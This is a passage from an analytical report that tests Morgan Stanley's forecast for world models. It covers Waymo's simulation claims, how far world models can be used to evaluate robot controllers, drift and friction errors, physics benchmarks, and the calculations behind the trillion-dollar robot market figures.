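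Waymo almost certainly drove most of its "billions of miles" of virtual tests without this model, although Wallstreetcn's account of the note says it drove them in the model. Waymo gave the figure when it announced the model, to describe what its software was already doing. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) also treats those miles as already driven, with more to come in the new model. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes an earlier system that could generate entire journeys, including an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas.

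The best commercial example in Morgan Stanley's note is therefore mainly evidence for simulation, not for the new kind of world model. Mileage is also a poor measure of testing, because a virtual mile on an empty road counts as much as one with a near miss. The announcement doesn't include the number of different situations covered in the billions of miles.

### Whether simulated results predict real ones

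A simulated test is useful only if the software would behave the same way on a real road. Waabi, another self-driving company, defines a simulator's realism this way and doesn't require the pictures to look real. Waymo likewise wrote in 2021 that simulated events must predict real ones. Its 2026 announcement shows many convincing scenes but gives no figures for how well simulated results agree with those from the road.

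*Sim2Val* (2025) makes this comparison for a different driving system. The researchers replayed the first two seconds of events from road tests in a simulator, then let the software drive for the next eight. They report a high correlation between simulated and real measurements, such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from the nearest other road user.

Simulation can replace more road tests when its results correlate closely with real ones. When a developer uses simulation to correct a real-world average, the number of real events needed for a given precision falls, at best, to 1 − ρ² of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. If ρ were 0.8, the developer would still need at least 36% of the original road tests.

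Claims that a simulator has passed validation should be read with care. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a research review, points out that the "real" side of a comparison may itself be partly simulated, for example a real car in simulated traffic. The review also allows for studies that make no explicit comparison with reality.

Waymo has perhaps the most to gain from presenting simulation as a substitute for road testing, yet its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations that its cars meet when they drive themselves. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for releasing the company's software, because no single measure or method can establish safety.

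Events in November 2026 showed why it is cautious. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt, but the state's motor vehicle department said that such incidents kept happening despite corrective action. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had driven into closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier recall also involved cars entering freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

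Waymo says it tests improvements in its simulator before releasing them. The recurring incidents show that billions of virtual miles can still leave a serious weakness in handling closures, which are far more common than an elephant in the road. They don't prove that the simulator was inaccurate. Waymo may have used an older system to simulate closures like these, or may never have simulated them at all, and a simulator can reveal a failure only if its scenes include the conditions that cause it.

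### Testing robots inside video models

Robot developers save many versions of a controller during training, and their more modest goal is to learn which one to try on the real machine. Wang and colleagues ran versions of four controllers from 20 starting positions per task, both in their world model and on the real robot. The controllers that did better in the world model generally did better on the robot. On three of the four tasks, the scores in the world model were slightly too high. All the starting positions came from the range the model had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

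World Labs included unfamiliar positions in a test where a robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. It ran each version of the controller 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in the real world, and reports that the versions ranked in the same order both times. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about two percentage points with 2,000 trials and about ten with 100. The simulation can therefore separate two versions that are five points apart, but there are too few real trials to confirm that their order is right.

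Google's Gemini Robotics team has also tested robot controllers inside its Veo video model. *DeltaWorld* (2026) summarises several other projects and says that world models preserve the ranking of controllers "to some extent".

A world model that ranks controllers correctly is good enough for a robotics laboratory choosing between them, but may be useless as evidence for a regulator judging their safety. Suppose two controllers succeed 95% and 90% of the time in a world model, but 85% and 80% of the time in reality. The laboratory would still pick the better one, but a regulator who used its simulated score to predict failures would expect 5 in 100 attempts and get 15.

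A world model that works well for testing controllers doesn't necessarily produce good data for training them. *DexTouch-WM* compared world models that gave similar results when used for testing and found that controllers didn't necessarily learn equally well from their data.

Companies developing self-driving cars almost have to use simulation, because they can't wait for enough rare events to happen on the road. But the simulator doesn't have to be a learned world model, and Waymo was running a commercial service long before it had one based on Genie 3. A learned model helps engineers create scenes they would struggle to build by hand. It has not been proven that results from Waymo's new model predict what its cars will do on the road. For robots, world models help developers decide which controllers to test on hardware.

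### Choosing actions with V-JEPA 2

Planning while the machine is running is the use closest to Morgan Stanley's "imagination engine". The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts abstract representations instead of pictures. Its training included only 62 hours of robot video, yet it controlled robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. According to AWS, it succeeded 80% of the time at picking up objects and putting them elsewhere, without being trained on that task.

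Meta's paper on V-JEPA 2 shows that the 80% result was for a cup and that the result for a box was 65%. The researchers gave the robot a photograph of the desired result and, for these longer tasks, photographs of the steps in between. The planning program scored each possible movement by how close the representation of its predicted result was to that of the photograph. V-JEPA 2 did far better than Octo, an older controller that goes directly from images to movements.

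Each action took about 16 seconds to plan, compared with about four minutes when the same procedure used Nvidia's Cosmos, which had to generate video. Even at the faster rate, a movement of ten actions requires 2 minutes 40 seconds of calculation. That may be tolerable for a robot stacking boxes overnight, but it is too slow for a car or a robot that has to catch a slipping cup.

Faster chips and smaller models will reduce the delay. Developers can also avoid it by moving the planning into training, as with the Dreamer agents, which learn from a world model's rollouts. AWS reports that Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft*, a task that takes about 20,000 consecutive decisions, without playing the game during training. But such an agent uses the world model for training experience, not to choose actions while it runs.

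### How VLAs manage without predictions

A VLA skips the search and does not have to predict what its movements would do. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to connect images and text, then add a part that outputs motor commands. Given images from the robot's cameras and a person's instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", the VLA produces a short series of movements. The robot carries them out and takes new images, and the process repeats. In training, developers compare the VLA's movements with those of a human operator in the same situation and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

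Some of the best evidence that robots can work without world models comes from the study that Morgan Stanley probably cited in favour of them. After training on real demonstrations, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, which takes no written instructions, each averaged about 90% success without using a world model during the tasks. The tasks were short and the conditions familiar, but many factory jobs are like that too.

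Chinese robot makers have built products on the same approach, with VLAs such as GO-1 and GraspVLA. *世界模型风起* (王 and 杨, 2026) reports that problems appeared as the companies moved from the laboratory to mass production. Real data was expensive, and a robot that had mastered a task might need further adaptation for a different object or workstation. AWS cites a University of Pennsylvania test in which robots trained by imitation succeeded only 16.7% of the time in unfamiliar conditions.

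AWS concludes that robots need to explore and learn from failure, and says that every documented robot that has worked for ten hours or more without help learned by trial and error. This is a stronger argument for practice than for world models, because robots can also practise in the real world. In HIL-SERL, for example, which *WorldSample* (2026) uses as a baseline, the robot improves through its own attempts and a person steps in when necessary. An investor in AI companies, including one that is developing a rival to today's world models, co-wrote the AWS article.

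The better argument for planning with a world model is that it can help a robot pursue new goals. A model that can predict how a cup moves can help a robot put the cup on a shelf, turn it upside down or push it out of the way, because only the score for each outcome has to change. A VLA has to have learned something similar to the new task from its demonstrations. This flexibility could be decisive for robots in homes, where people ask for all sorts of things. V-JEPA 2's results are an early sign of it, but moving cups and boxes is much simpler than housework.

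### Combining the two

Many developers now combine VLAs with world models. Nvidia's DreamZero is a "world action model", which predicts the next state of the scene and the robot's next movements together. *on the current state of world models for physical intelligence* (vishruthb, 2026) contrasts it with π0.7, a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence that builds on still images paired with text. Learning from video should teach DreamZero more about motion, and it can attempt tasks it hasn't practised. But when it predicts the scene incorrectly, its movements are wrong too.

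A looser combination keeps the two parts separate. One program proposes several movements, a world model predicts the result of each, and a third program picks the best. In FOREWARN, a system described by Wang and colleagues, a vision-language model makes the choice. This approach needs far fewer predictions than V-JEPA 2's search because the world model only has to evaluate a few plausible proposals. If all the proposals are bad, the robot will still choose a bad movement.

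Self-driving cars have combined prediction and control for longer, because a driver has to anticipate what other people will do. In Waymo's system, one component predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates possible paths for the car, and a separate program on board checks the chosen path. Another component, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo calls the whole underlying system a world model. It would meet the narrow definition only if its predictions changed with the car's own planned action, and Waymo doesn't specify in its description whether they do. The model in the car has a different purpose from the one that generates simulated tornadoes for testing.

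To test whether prediction helps a robot as it works, researchers need to compare the same robot, with the same training, with prediction on and off. Fast-WAM comes closest to this comparison, and it did about as well without the prediction step as systems that kept it. If that result holds for harder tasks, a world model helps mostly through what the controller learns from it.

Robots demonstrably don't need a world model to choose their actions in familiar tasks. A world model could plausibly help with unfamiliar tasks, but this is unproven. Cars need to predict what other road users will do, but they don't need a model like Genie on board to do that. A manufacturer could therefore rely on world models throughout development and still sell machines that don't contain one.

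## Where world models get the physical world wrong

The forecast's third premise is that world models will become accurate enough for physical tasks. Morgan Stanley's team acknowledged the obstacles in March 2026. Since then, researchers have made progress in reducing drift in long rollouts, but less in modeling contact and friction. Scenes with several people or vehicles are still about as hard to model as they were.

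### Why long rollouts drift

An interactive world model generates a frame, or a short chunk of frames, adds it to the history, and uses that history to predict what comes next. This makes live output possible, but it also lets errors accumulate, as *LongForcing* (2026) explains. Suppose a model shows someone carrying a cup and draws the cup 1 mm out of place. The next prediction starts from the misplaced cup, and nothing in the history marks it as wrong. If each frame enlarges the error by 1%, then at 24 frames per second the cup is 11 mm out of place after ten seconds and 12 cm after twenty, when it appears to float beside the hand.

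Other errors happen all at once. The cup loses its handle, or an open door is shut when the camera returns to it. If each frame has a 0.1% chance of such an error, and nothing ever corrects it, the chance that a rollout is still free of errors after n frames is 0.999ⁿ. At 24 frames a second:

| Length of rollout | Frames | Free of errors at 0.1% per frame | Free of errors at 0.01% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
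| 10 seconds | 240 | 79% | 98% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 24% | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 2,880 | 6% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 14,400 | Less than one in a million | 24% |

At the higher rate, half of all rollouts contain an error within 29 seconds. For 90% of one-hour rollouts to stay free of errors, the chance of an error would have to fall to about one in 820,000 per frame. These rates are only illustrations. In practice, an error in one frame makes further errors more likely, while some errors disappear when the affected object leaves the picture for good.

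Drift is a smaller problem for a robot that plans its movements, because each new camera image replaces the predictions. Even with a 0.1% chance of error per frame, 95% of two-second rollouts would have no errors. Drift matters most when a world model has to simulate the world for minutes at a time, as in a game, a simulated drive or a robot's training inside the model.

The usual way of training makes drift worse. During training, the model continues recorded video, so the earlier frames are always correct. In use, it continues its own output, which may contain errors. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies this mismatch as a reason that errors compound. If the model generates a slightly bent cup, for example, it may bend the cup further in later frames because it was not trained to continue from flawed ones. *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists the typical symptoms: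 the picture gets worse, people and objects change identity, and movement slows or stops.

The most common remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes. In Matrix-Game 2.0, which the survey describes, the training program sometimes replaces a real past frame with one the model generated, and the model still has to produce a reasonable next frame. *AlayaWorld* (2026) keeps a bank of the model's past errors and adds them to later training examples. *Cycle-World* (2026) trains a second model to predict backwards, so that the forward model learns to produce futures that lead back to where they started. *LongForcing* gives some reason to expect such training to work. It found that the internal representations of 20 videos drifted in a shared direction, and a consistent bias is easier to correct than random noise.

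Memory is the other main remedy. A model that can look up what the kitchen looked like a minute ago doesn't have to generate it again from scratch. But consulting the entire history for every frame takes too much computation, so developers store a selection or a summary. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that prediction errors can enter the stored memory and affect everything generated afterwards. Stored 3D structure, like Marble's list of blobs, avoids this for walls and tables because their positions are fixed. It helps much less with a falling cup, because the model has to predict the cup's position.

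*Clean Forcing* (2026) gives some of the clearest figures for progress. Its correction method reduced measured drift by 48% in HY-WorldPlay, a model with a movable camera, and by 60% in OmniDreams, a driving model. The corrected driving videos also contained 17% less motion, and scenes with less motion are easier to keep consistent, so some of that 60% may not be a real improvement. In a separate 50-second test, the uncorrected model's picture quality declined throughout, while the corrected model's levelled off after ten seconds. Picture quality is a limited measure, though, because a sharp video can still show a cup falling at the wrong speed.

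*ABot-World-0* has "Infinite Interactive World Rollout" in its full title, but reports that long-range drift persists even in models trained on their own output. Sessions in Google's best-known world-model product are still limited to about a minute. According to Google DeepMind's product page, objects and details in Genie 4 drift more noticeably as a session goes on, as the user moves around and after several complex requests. The limit may partly reflect the cost of running the model, but nothing suggests that Google has solved drift.

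### Contact and friction

Jonas's team also worried about forces too small to see, such as the pressure of a fingertip. A robot that holds a cup between two fingers relies on friction. The cup stays up if:

2 × μ × N ≥ weight

N is the force with which each finger presses, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for surfaces that grip well. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 when the cup is dry, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If water lowers μ to 0.3, the minimum rises to 4.9. A robot that presses with 4 newtons will lift the dry cup and drop the wet one. If a worn motor delivers only 70% of those 4 newtons, or 2.8, the robot will drop the dry cup too.

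Friction keeps a cup from slipping in a robot's hand only if the grip force is above a minimum. Just below that minimum, the cup slides out, so an error of a few percent in the predicted force can turn a success into a failure. The same error in the cup's colour wouldn't affect the outcome.

Video contains little information about the forces involved in handling objects. Grips of 3 and 4 newtons on a cup look alike until it slips, and the fingers hide the surfaces that touch. In the trade report *From Words to Worlds*, Shimel (2026) gives the example of a recording of someone opening a drawer. It doesn't show how hard the person pulled, how much the drawer resisted or how many attempts failed before filming began.

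Missing information explains only some of these errors. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators with pairs of requests that differed in one physical detail, such as a dry road and an icy one. The two videos differed in the right way in 40.4% of pairs when the detail was the strength or speed of an action, 14.2% when it was surface friction, and 7.4% when it was an object's mass. The requests described the difference in words, so the models had the information but mostly failed to use it. Cai and colleagues suspect that models respond better to changes with dramatic visible effects, which are also common in training videos.

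Touch sensors supply some of what cameras miss. A sensor in a fingertip measures pressure directly and can detect a cup starting to slip before it visibly moves, giving the robot time to tighten its grip. *DexTouch-WM*, which predicts touch readings along with images, shows that a world model can learn from such data. But people have never uploaded touch recordings the way they upload video. Useful recordings would combine images, forces, joint positions and touch at each moment, and Shimel points out that recordings from one robot arm may not suit another.

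Hybrid systems such as Cosmos Transfer instead use a physics engine to compute motion. The engine's rules include friction, but someone still has to supply the right value of μ. Developers often vary it from one simulated attempt to the next, so that the controller learns a grip that works across the range. For the cup, 5 newtons is enough whether μ is 0.3 or 0.5, but that is a firmer grip than a dry cup needs and might crush one made of paper.

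The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a robot controller moves from simulation to the real world. Runway, a video-generation company, has reported one of the best results in closing it. It tested eight robot controllers both in its world model and in reality, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of results. Shimel cautions that eight controllers on one type of robot can't establish general reliability. With so few controllers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99.

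Generated training data can also pass a world model's errors on to the robot controller trained on it. If the model underestimates how slippery a wet cup is, a controller that practises in it will learn too weak a grip over thousands of attempts. Developers can guard against this by testing the controller on a real robot and using its failures to correct the model. This takes robot time, the expense that generated data was supposed to reduce.

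### Limited control and several agents

A world model can compare two actions only if its inputs distinguish between them. Suppose a model has a single command for "push". Some of its training videos show gentle pushes that move a cup 2 cm, and others show hard ones that knock it off the table. Since both carry the same label, the model can't predict which result a new push will have, and can only output one of them or spread its prediction over both.

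More detailed commands solve that problem, but training data can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to estimate the effect of most commands from similar ones. The first Genie has eight action codes available for each frame. A robot arm with seven joints and 256 settings for each has about 72 quadrillion possible commands.

When Genie 3 launched, The Decoder listed its restricted range of actions as one of its limitations. Genie 4 has improved on this, mainly through typed requests. In a test described by 虎嗅网, a user typed that a mouse at a Victorian tea table grew wings and flew, and the mouse took off and landed on a coffee cup. This control is excellent for entertainment, but an engineer who wants to know what a real mouse would do needs a model in which the mouse can't grow wings and fly. Words are also too vague for controlling a robot, since "push the cup gently" could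 mean 7.5 cm or 8 cm. Models such as V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos 3 accept numerical movements instead, but they need training recordings that include those movements.

Other people, including drivers, make prediction harder because they make their own choices. If five nearby road users can each brake, continue or turn, there are 243 possible combinations (3⁵) at a single moment. Each person's choice also depends on the others', and a camera can't record what anyone intends to do. A model that generates only one convincing future leaves out the other 242, including any in which somebody gets hurt.

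Cai and colleagues found that the models handle the timing of actions poorly. In one test, a car accelerates either before or after the car ahead speeds up. The gap between the cars should be very different in the two cases, but in one pair of generated videos it was almost the same. Across all the timing tests, the best model produced the right difference in outcome in only 25.6% of pairs. Commercial models outscored open ones by 23.2 points on action strength but by only 5.9 points on timing, so the methods that improved results on strength have done little for timing.

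DeepMind said Genie 3 had difficulty with interactions between several agents, according to Wallstreetcn, and still calls them an ongoing research challenge on its Genie 4 product page. Self-driving companies are better placed to model these interactions because they have years of recordings of what their cars did and how other drivers reacted. Those recordings cover only driving, so a robot in a busy kitchen would need its own.

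### What the benchmarks measure

In March, Jonas's team complained that there was no accepted way to measure the quality of long interactions. Many benchmarks now test physical prediction, but the main ones use clips of a few seconds, so long interactions still lack an accepted measure of their quality.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, give video models a starting picture and a description of an experiment, then use software to track the objects in the generated videos and measure their motion. The tests rely on ratios, so nobody has to know the scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the distance it covers, however fast it is thrown. Eight models produced 1,280 videos of 40 experiments. The best, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 42.46. Computer animations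 that obeyed the laws of physics averaged 97.53 on the physics part of the score, so faulty measurement can't explain most of the shortfall.

All eight models scored at least 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels, but none scored above 27 for a collision between two equal masses. Free fall was almost as difficult, with an average score of 26.61, even though every video passed a check that the object stayed visible and moved continuously. Passing that check is worth 12 to 15 points, which leaves a physics score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. A cup that starts from rest should fall four times as far in two frames as in one, and nine times as far in three. A cup that fell at a steady speed would fail this test, though many viewers would accept it.

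The scoring is strict, so a low score can mean that a motion is only moderately wrong. In one pendulum test, a 20% error halves the score. People also find these judgments difficult. When Gao and colleagues compared videos in pairs, their software agreed with a human's ranking 52% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 57% of the time.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of 66 real experiments. Each experiment was filmed twice, and the second take sets the maximum score of 100%, because repeated runs of the same experiment differ slightly. In *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), Rädsch, Asano and colleagues checked the 198 reference videos and found unclear instructions in 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. Their corrections changed the ranking of six models about as much as reversing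 the order of a quarter of the model pairs would. On the corrected version, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a score of 45.5%, the highest of 17 models in September.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) compares how well people and models tell possible events from impossible ones, such as a solid object stopping at a wall or passing through it. People were almost perfect, while most models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

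### The 52% result

The most widely quoted result is a best score of 52% on a 2026 "What-If" benchmark. Shimel's report shows it in a chart labelled "% correct". The figure comes from a May 2026 paper by Cai and colleagues, in which Grok Imagine scored highest, at 51.7%.

That score is the average of four pass rates, not the share of pairs the model got right. Grok Imagine's two videos showed different actions, as requested, in 49.2% of pairs. Their motion diverged in a physically plausible way in 42.6%, the background stayed the same in 69.7%, and the outcomes differed as they should in 45.1%. A model that produced the same video twice would pass only the background check and score 25%, slightly below the four open models' average of 27.8%.

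In Cai and colleagues' results, few pairs seem to have videos that each look right but differ from each other in the wrong way, although the paper emphasises such pairs. The tests covered nine models and 319 pairs, or 2,871 cases. Both videos passed every individual check in only 314 cases, and about 92% of those also had the right difference in outcome. Nearly all the failures therefore involved at least one video that was faulty by itself.

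An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the videos. It agreed with human judges 82.3% of the time, nearly as often as humans agreed with each other (84.0%). The choice of models is a bigger limitation, because all nine are general video generators that take written requests. Genie, V-JEPA 2 and Waymo's simulator were not among them. The result shows that video generators make poor simulators when words are the only control, but not how well a model trained on a robot's actual movements would do.

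### Realistic pictures and correct physics

A model can produce realistic images without getting the physics right, partly because training on pixels rewards accurate texture and lighting more than the exact motion of a small object. In Cai and colleagues' test, HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check in 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. It had learned what plausible motion looks like but not how the motion should change with the conditions. A physics engine, by contrast, can calculate a fall correctly while showing it with plain grey blocks.

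Building models that don't generate images, as LeCun recommends, hasn't yet solved the problem. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) used probes to read information from V-JEPA 2's representations of the *IntPhys 2* videos. The probes identified which of four appearances a scene had with about 98% accuracy, but distinguished possible events from impossible ones with only about 58% accuracy. The two tasks aren't equally hard, so the gap doesn't measure how much physics the model has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) ran similar tests on video generators and on models like V-JEPA 2, and found accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% for both, with neither approach clearly ahead on this benchmark.

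A world model can be nearly as accurate as people overall and still judge individual situations differently. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), V-JEPA 2 correctly answered 73.2% of questions about physical events in videos, compared with 74.2% for people. But the models in the study often disagreed with people about individual videos. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.906 and with the models at 0.484. Someone supervising a robot using such a model would therefore have trouble predicting which situations it would misjudge.

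### How much accuracy different uses need

No single score would make world models "accurate enough", because the cost of an error varies so much:

| Use | What the model has to get right | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Film scenes and concept art | A few seconds that look convincing | The artist generates another version |
| Games | Consistent places and rules for hours | The player loses progress or gives up |
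| Comparing robot controllers | Which controller is better | The developer tests the wrong one first |
| Warehouse robots | Contact and friction, thousands of times a day | Dropped or damaged goods |
| Self-driving cars | Rare events that involve other people | Injury or death |
| Surgery | The response of one patient's tissue to force | Harm that may be permanent |

Game players accept odd physics, but they notice when a house changes while they are looking away. TechSpot reports that Google described Genie 3 in a presentation as not yet good enough for professional game development.

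A warehouse robot that handles 1,000 items a day with 99% success leaves ten for a person to handle, which may be acceptable. Errors are far less acceptable in surgery. If an operation takes 500 movements and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, only 61% of operations will have no serious errors. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 50,000 movements. A surgeon could catch some of the errors, but only with enough warning, so a model that recognises unfamiliar conditions and stops may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that always makes a confident prediction.

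The evidence fits Morgan Stanley's expectation that world models will spread first in digital content, where mistakes do little harm. But the bank's largest published figures for related products are for humanoid robots and robotaxis, which need kinds of accuracy that today's models lack.

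## How the trillion-dollar figures are calculated

The forecast's fourth premise is that the physical economy offers a market this large. Nobody has published a calculation that produces $10 trillion for world models. The best available test is to compare the figure with Morgan Stanley's forecast of customer spending on machines that might use these models. The comparison requires care because the trillions in such forecasts may refer to a year's sales, the wages for a certain kind of work, ten years of building costs or a company's market value.

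### What a trillion dollars can mean

A total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if every possible customer bought its product. In *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, Nolan (2026) distinguishes a TAM from a sales forecast. Start-ups use TAMs to attract venture capital, and companies about to go public use them to justify a price far above what their current revenue would support.

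*Bayes and Base Rates*, a paper by Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) for Morgan Stanley's Counterpoint Global investment team, uses a stricter definition of a market's size. It counts only the revenue a company could earn while creating value for its shareholders, which requires a return on investment above the cost of capital. By this definition, demand for a robot that customers would buy only at a price that loses the maker money adds nothing to the market.

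People often quote a TAM alongside other large sums that measure something else:

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | What customers pay in one year | $25 trillion for robots in 2050 |
| Wages | What employers pay people for work that machines might do | $40 trillion for all the world's workers |
| Cumulative investment | What companies spend on buildings and equipment over several years | $2.9 trillion for data centres through 2028 |
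| Stock-market value | What investors pay for a claim on all of a company's future profits | $1.77 trillion for SpaceX when it listed |

These quantities differ greatly. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, according to *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so investors valued the company at about 95 times its annual sales. World models could therefore produce a trillion-dollar company while customers spend only tens of billions a year on them. Adding up several years also makes a figure larger. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $25 trillion is for 2050 alone, and steady growth between its 2040 and 2050 forecasts would give a total of about $165 trillion for the ten years ending in 2050.

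Morgan Stanley's *AI Guidebook* of September 2026 shows how much wages can differ from revenue. According to 鲍's *30万亿知识工作、30万亿消费市场*, the bank described an opportunity of $20 trillion to $30 trillion in knowledge work and about $30 trillion in consumer spending, but expected businesses to spend only about $800 billion on AI in 2027. It based that figure on cloud computing, which took 4% of IT budgets in its second year. Since $800 billion is 4% of $20 trillion, the bank seems to have applied that percentage to the whole value of knowledge work, which is much larger than IT budgets.

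### From wages to sales

Jonas's calculation for physical AI also starts with labour. As Maliarenko reports, he multiplied the world's workforce of about 4 billion people by $10,000, which is presumably a rough average for a year's pay:

4 billion × $10,000 = $40 trillion

That is a third of world GDP, which is about $120 trillion. An earlier report from the bank, *The Humanoid 100*, gave a larger figure. Robotics and Automation News quotes its claim that the physical embodiment of AI "touches a $60 trillion TAM", which would be half of world GDP.

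The $40 trillion is an estimate of what employers pay for work, and robot makers could collect only part of it. Robots won't be able to do some of the work, and employers have little reason to switch if a robot costs as much as a person. If robots could do a quarter of the world's work, and employers paid robot makers half of the wages they saved, sales would be $5 trillion a year ($40 trillion × 25% × 50%). If robots could do only a tenth of the work, and competition pushed their price down to a fifth of the wage, sales would be $800 billion. The size of the market depends almost entirely on these percentages, which can't be worked out from the $40 trillion figure.

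The low price in the second example would benefit the world but make the forecast less likely to come true. If many companies can make a capable robot, most of the savings go to their customers as lower prices. Robots could then produce trillions of dollars a year in economic benefit while their makers earned far less.

The wage bill isn't a strict upper limit either. Cheap robots might do work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as weeding a large field by hand every day. Wages will also have risen by 2050.

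Morgan Stanley's own price forecasts allow a rough check. The bank expects a humanoid to cost about $50,000 in rich countries by 2050, and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. If it lasts five years, that is $10,000 or $3,000 a year, before electricity and repairs. A robot that costs $10,000 a year saves nothing when it replaces a worker on the average pay in Jonas's sum, unless it works longer hours, but it could save a good deal where the same job pays $40,000. The profitable market for robots is therefore smaller, and more concentrated in rich countries, than the number of workers suggests.

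### The $25 trillion robot forecast

Jonas's team also made a forecast of actual sales, which is more useful than a wage bill because it has dates and quantities. The main figures appear in Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Yearbook (Part One)* (2025). Dividing sales by units gives the revenue per robot:

| Year | Sales | Robots sold | Revenue per robot | Yearly growth in sales since the previous date |
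|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $100 billion | 24 million | $4,200 | |
| 2030 | $500 billion | 90 million | $5,600 | 38% |
| 2040 | $9 trillion | 600 million | $15,000 | 34% |
| 2050 | $25 trillion | 1.4 billion | $17,900 | 11% |

Sales grow 250-fold over 25 years, which is about 25% a year:

250^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 0.247

This growth combines a 58-fold rise in unit sales with a 4.3-fold rise in revenue per robot. If revenue per robot stayed at $4,200, total revenue in 2050 would be $5.8 trillion. More than three-quarters of the $25 trillion therefore depends on customers buying more expensive kinds of robot, although the bank expects the price of a humanoid to fall.

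The breakdown by machine explains the change. 陳, a journalist at the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, gives these figures for 2050:

| Machine | Sales in 2050 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | $7.5 trillion | 30% |
| Self-driving vehicles | $5.6 trillion | 22% |
| Service robots | $5.0 trillion | 20% |
| Drones and other aircraft | $4.7 trillion | 19% |
| Home and industrial robots | $2.2 trillion | 9% |

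Humanoids and self-driving vehicles make up just over half of the forecast total, and customers buy very few of either today. Much of the spending on self-driving vehicles would replace spending on ordinary cars. The forecast covers hardware, so it presumably counts the full price of a robotaxi, including parts unrelated to AI, such as seats and tyres.

The forecast also depends on how long robots last. Morgan Stanley expects 6.5 billion robots to be in use in 2050. If unit sales grow steadily from 2040, customers will have bought about that many in the previous five and a half years, so the average robot must last roughly that long. If robots lasted ten years, customers could keep the same number in use by buying about 920 million a year instead of 1.4 billion. At the same price per robot, the market would shrink to about $16.5 trillion.

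Investors also have to discount a sum so far in the future. A dollar invested at 10% a year, a return they might reasonably want from such an uncertain bet, would grow to $9.85 between 2026 and 2050. Working backwards gives the value today of the forecast sales:

$25 trillion ÷ 1.1²⁴ ≈ $2.5 trillion

At 7% a year, the answer would be $4.9 trillion. Both figures are the present value of one year's revenue. To value the whole industry, an investor would have to estimate each year's profit and discount it to the present.

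### Two forecasts for humanoids

Humanoid robots are the largest item in the forecast and probably the least certain. In 2025 the bank expected them to be a $5 trillion market by 2050, with just over a billion in use. Its web page is inconsistent about whether the $5 trillion includes supply chains, repair and support. OODA Loop gives a more precise figure of $4.7 trillion in annual revenue, about twice the combined sales of the world's 20 largest carmakers.

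The later figure of $7.5 trillion is 50% higher than the earlier one. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports it alongside a forecast of about a billion robots worldwide, almost the same number as before. The forecast for China is unchanged at 302.3 million. The extra revenue must therefore come mainly from higher prices, faster replacement or a broader definition of the market.

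Price could explain the whole difference between $7.5 trillion and $5 trillion. 陳 reports an estimate based on a price of $75,000 per humanoid in 2050. At that price, $7.5 trillion would buy 100 million humanoids a year. At $50,000, the price the bank had forecast for rich countries, the same number would cost $5 trillion.

The higher price is hard to reconcile with the bank's forecast for the next few years. According to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley expects sales of humanoids in China to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, when it expects companies to ship 446,000. That is about $33,600 each, less than half the $75,000 in 陳's account of 2050. Humanoids in 2050 may be far more capable, and those sold in other countries may cost more. But mass production usually makes machines cheaper, and the bank assumed in its 2025 forecast that it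 would.

The bank expected nearly all of the growth to come after 2035. OODA Loop reports that it forecast 13 million humanoids in use by that year, just over 1% of the number for 2050. Low sales for most of the next decade would therefore be consistent with the forecast. Jonas said in late 2026 that humanoids were still far from doing useful work at scale, according to 24/7 Wall St.

### What $10 trillion would mean for world models

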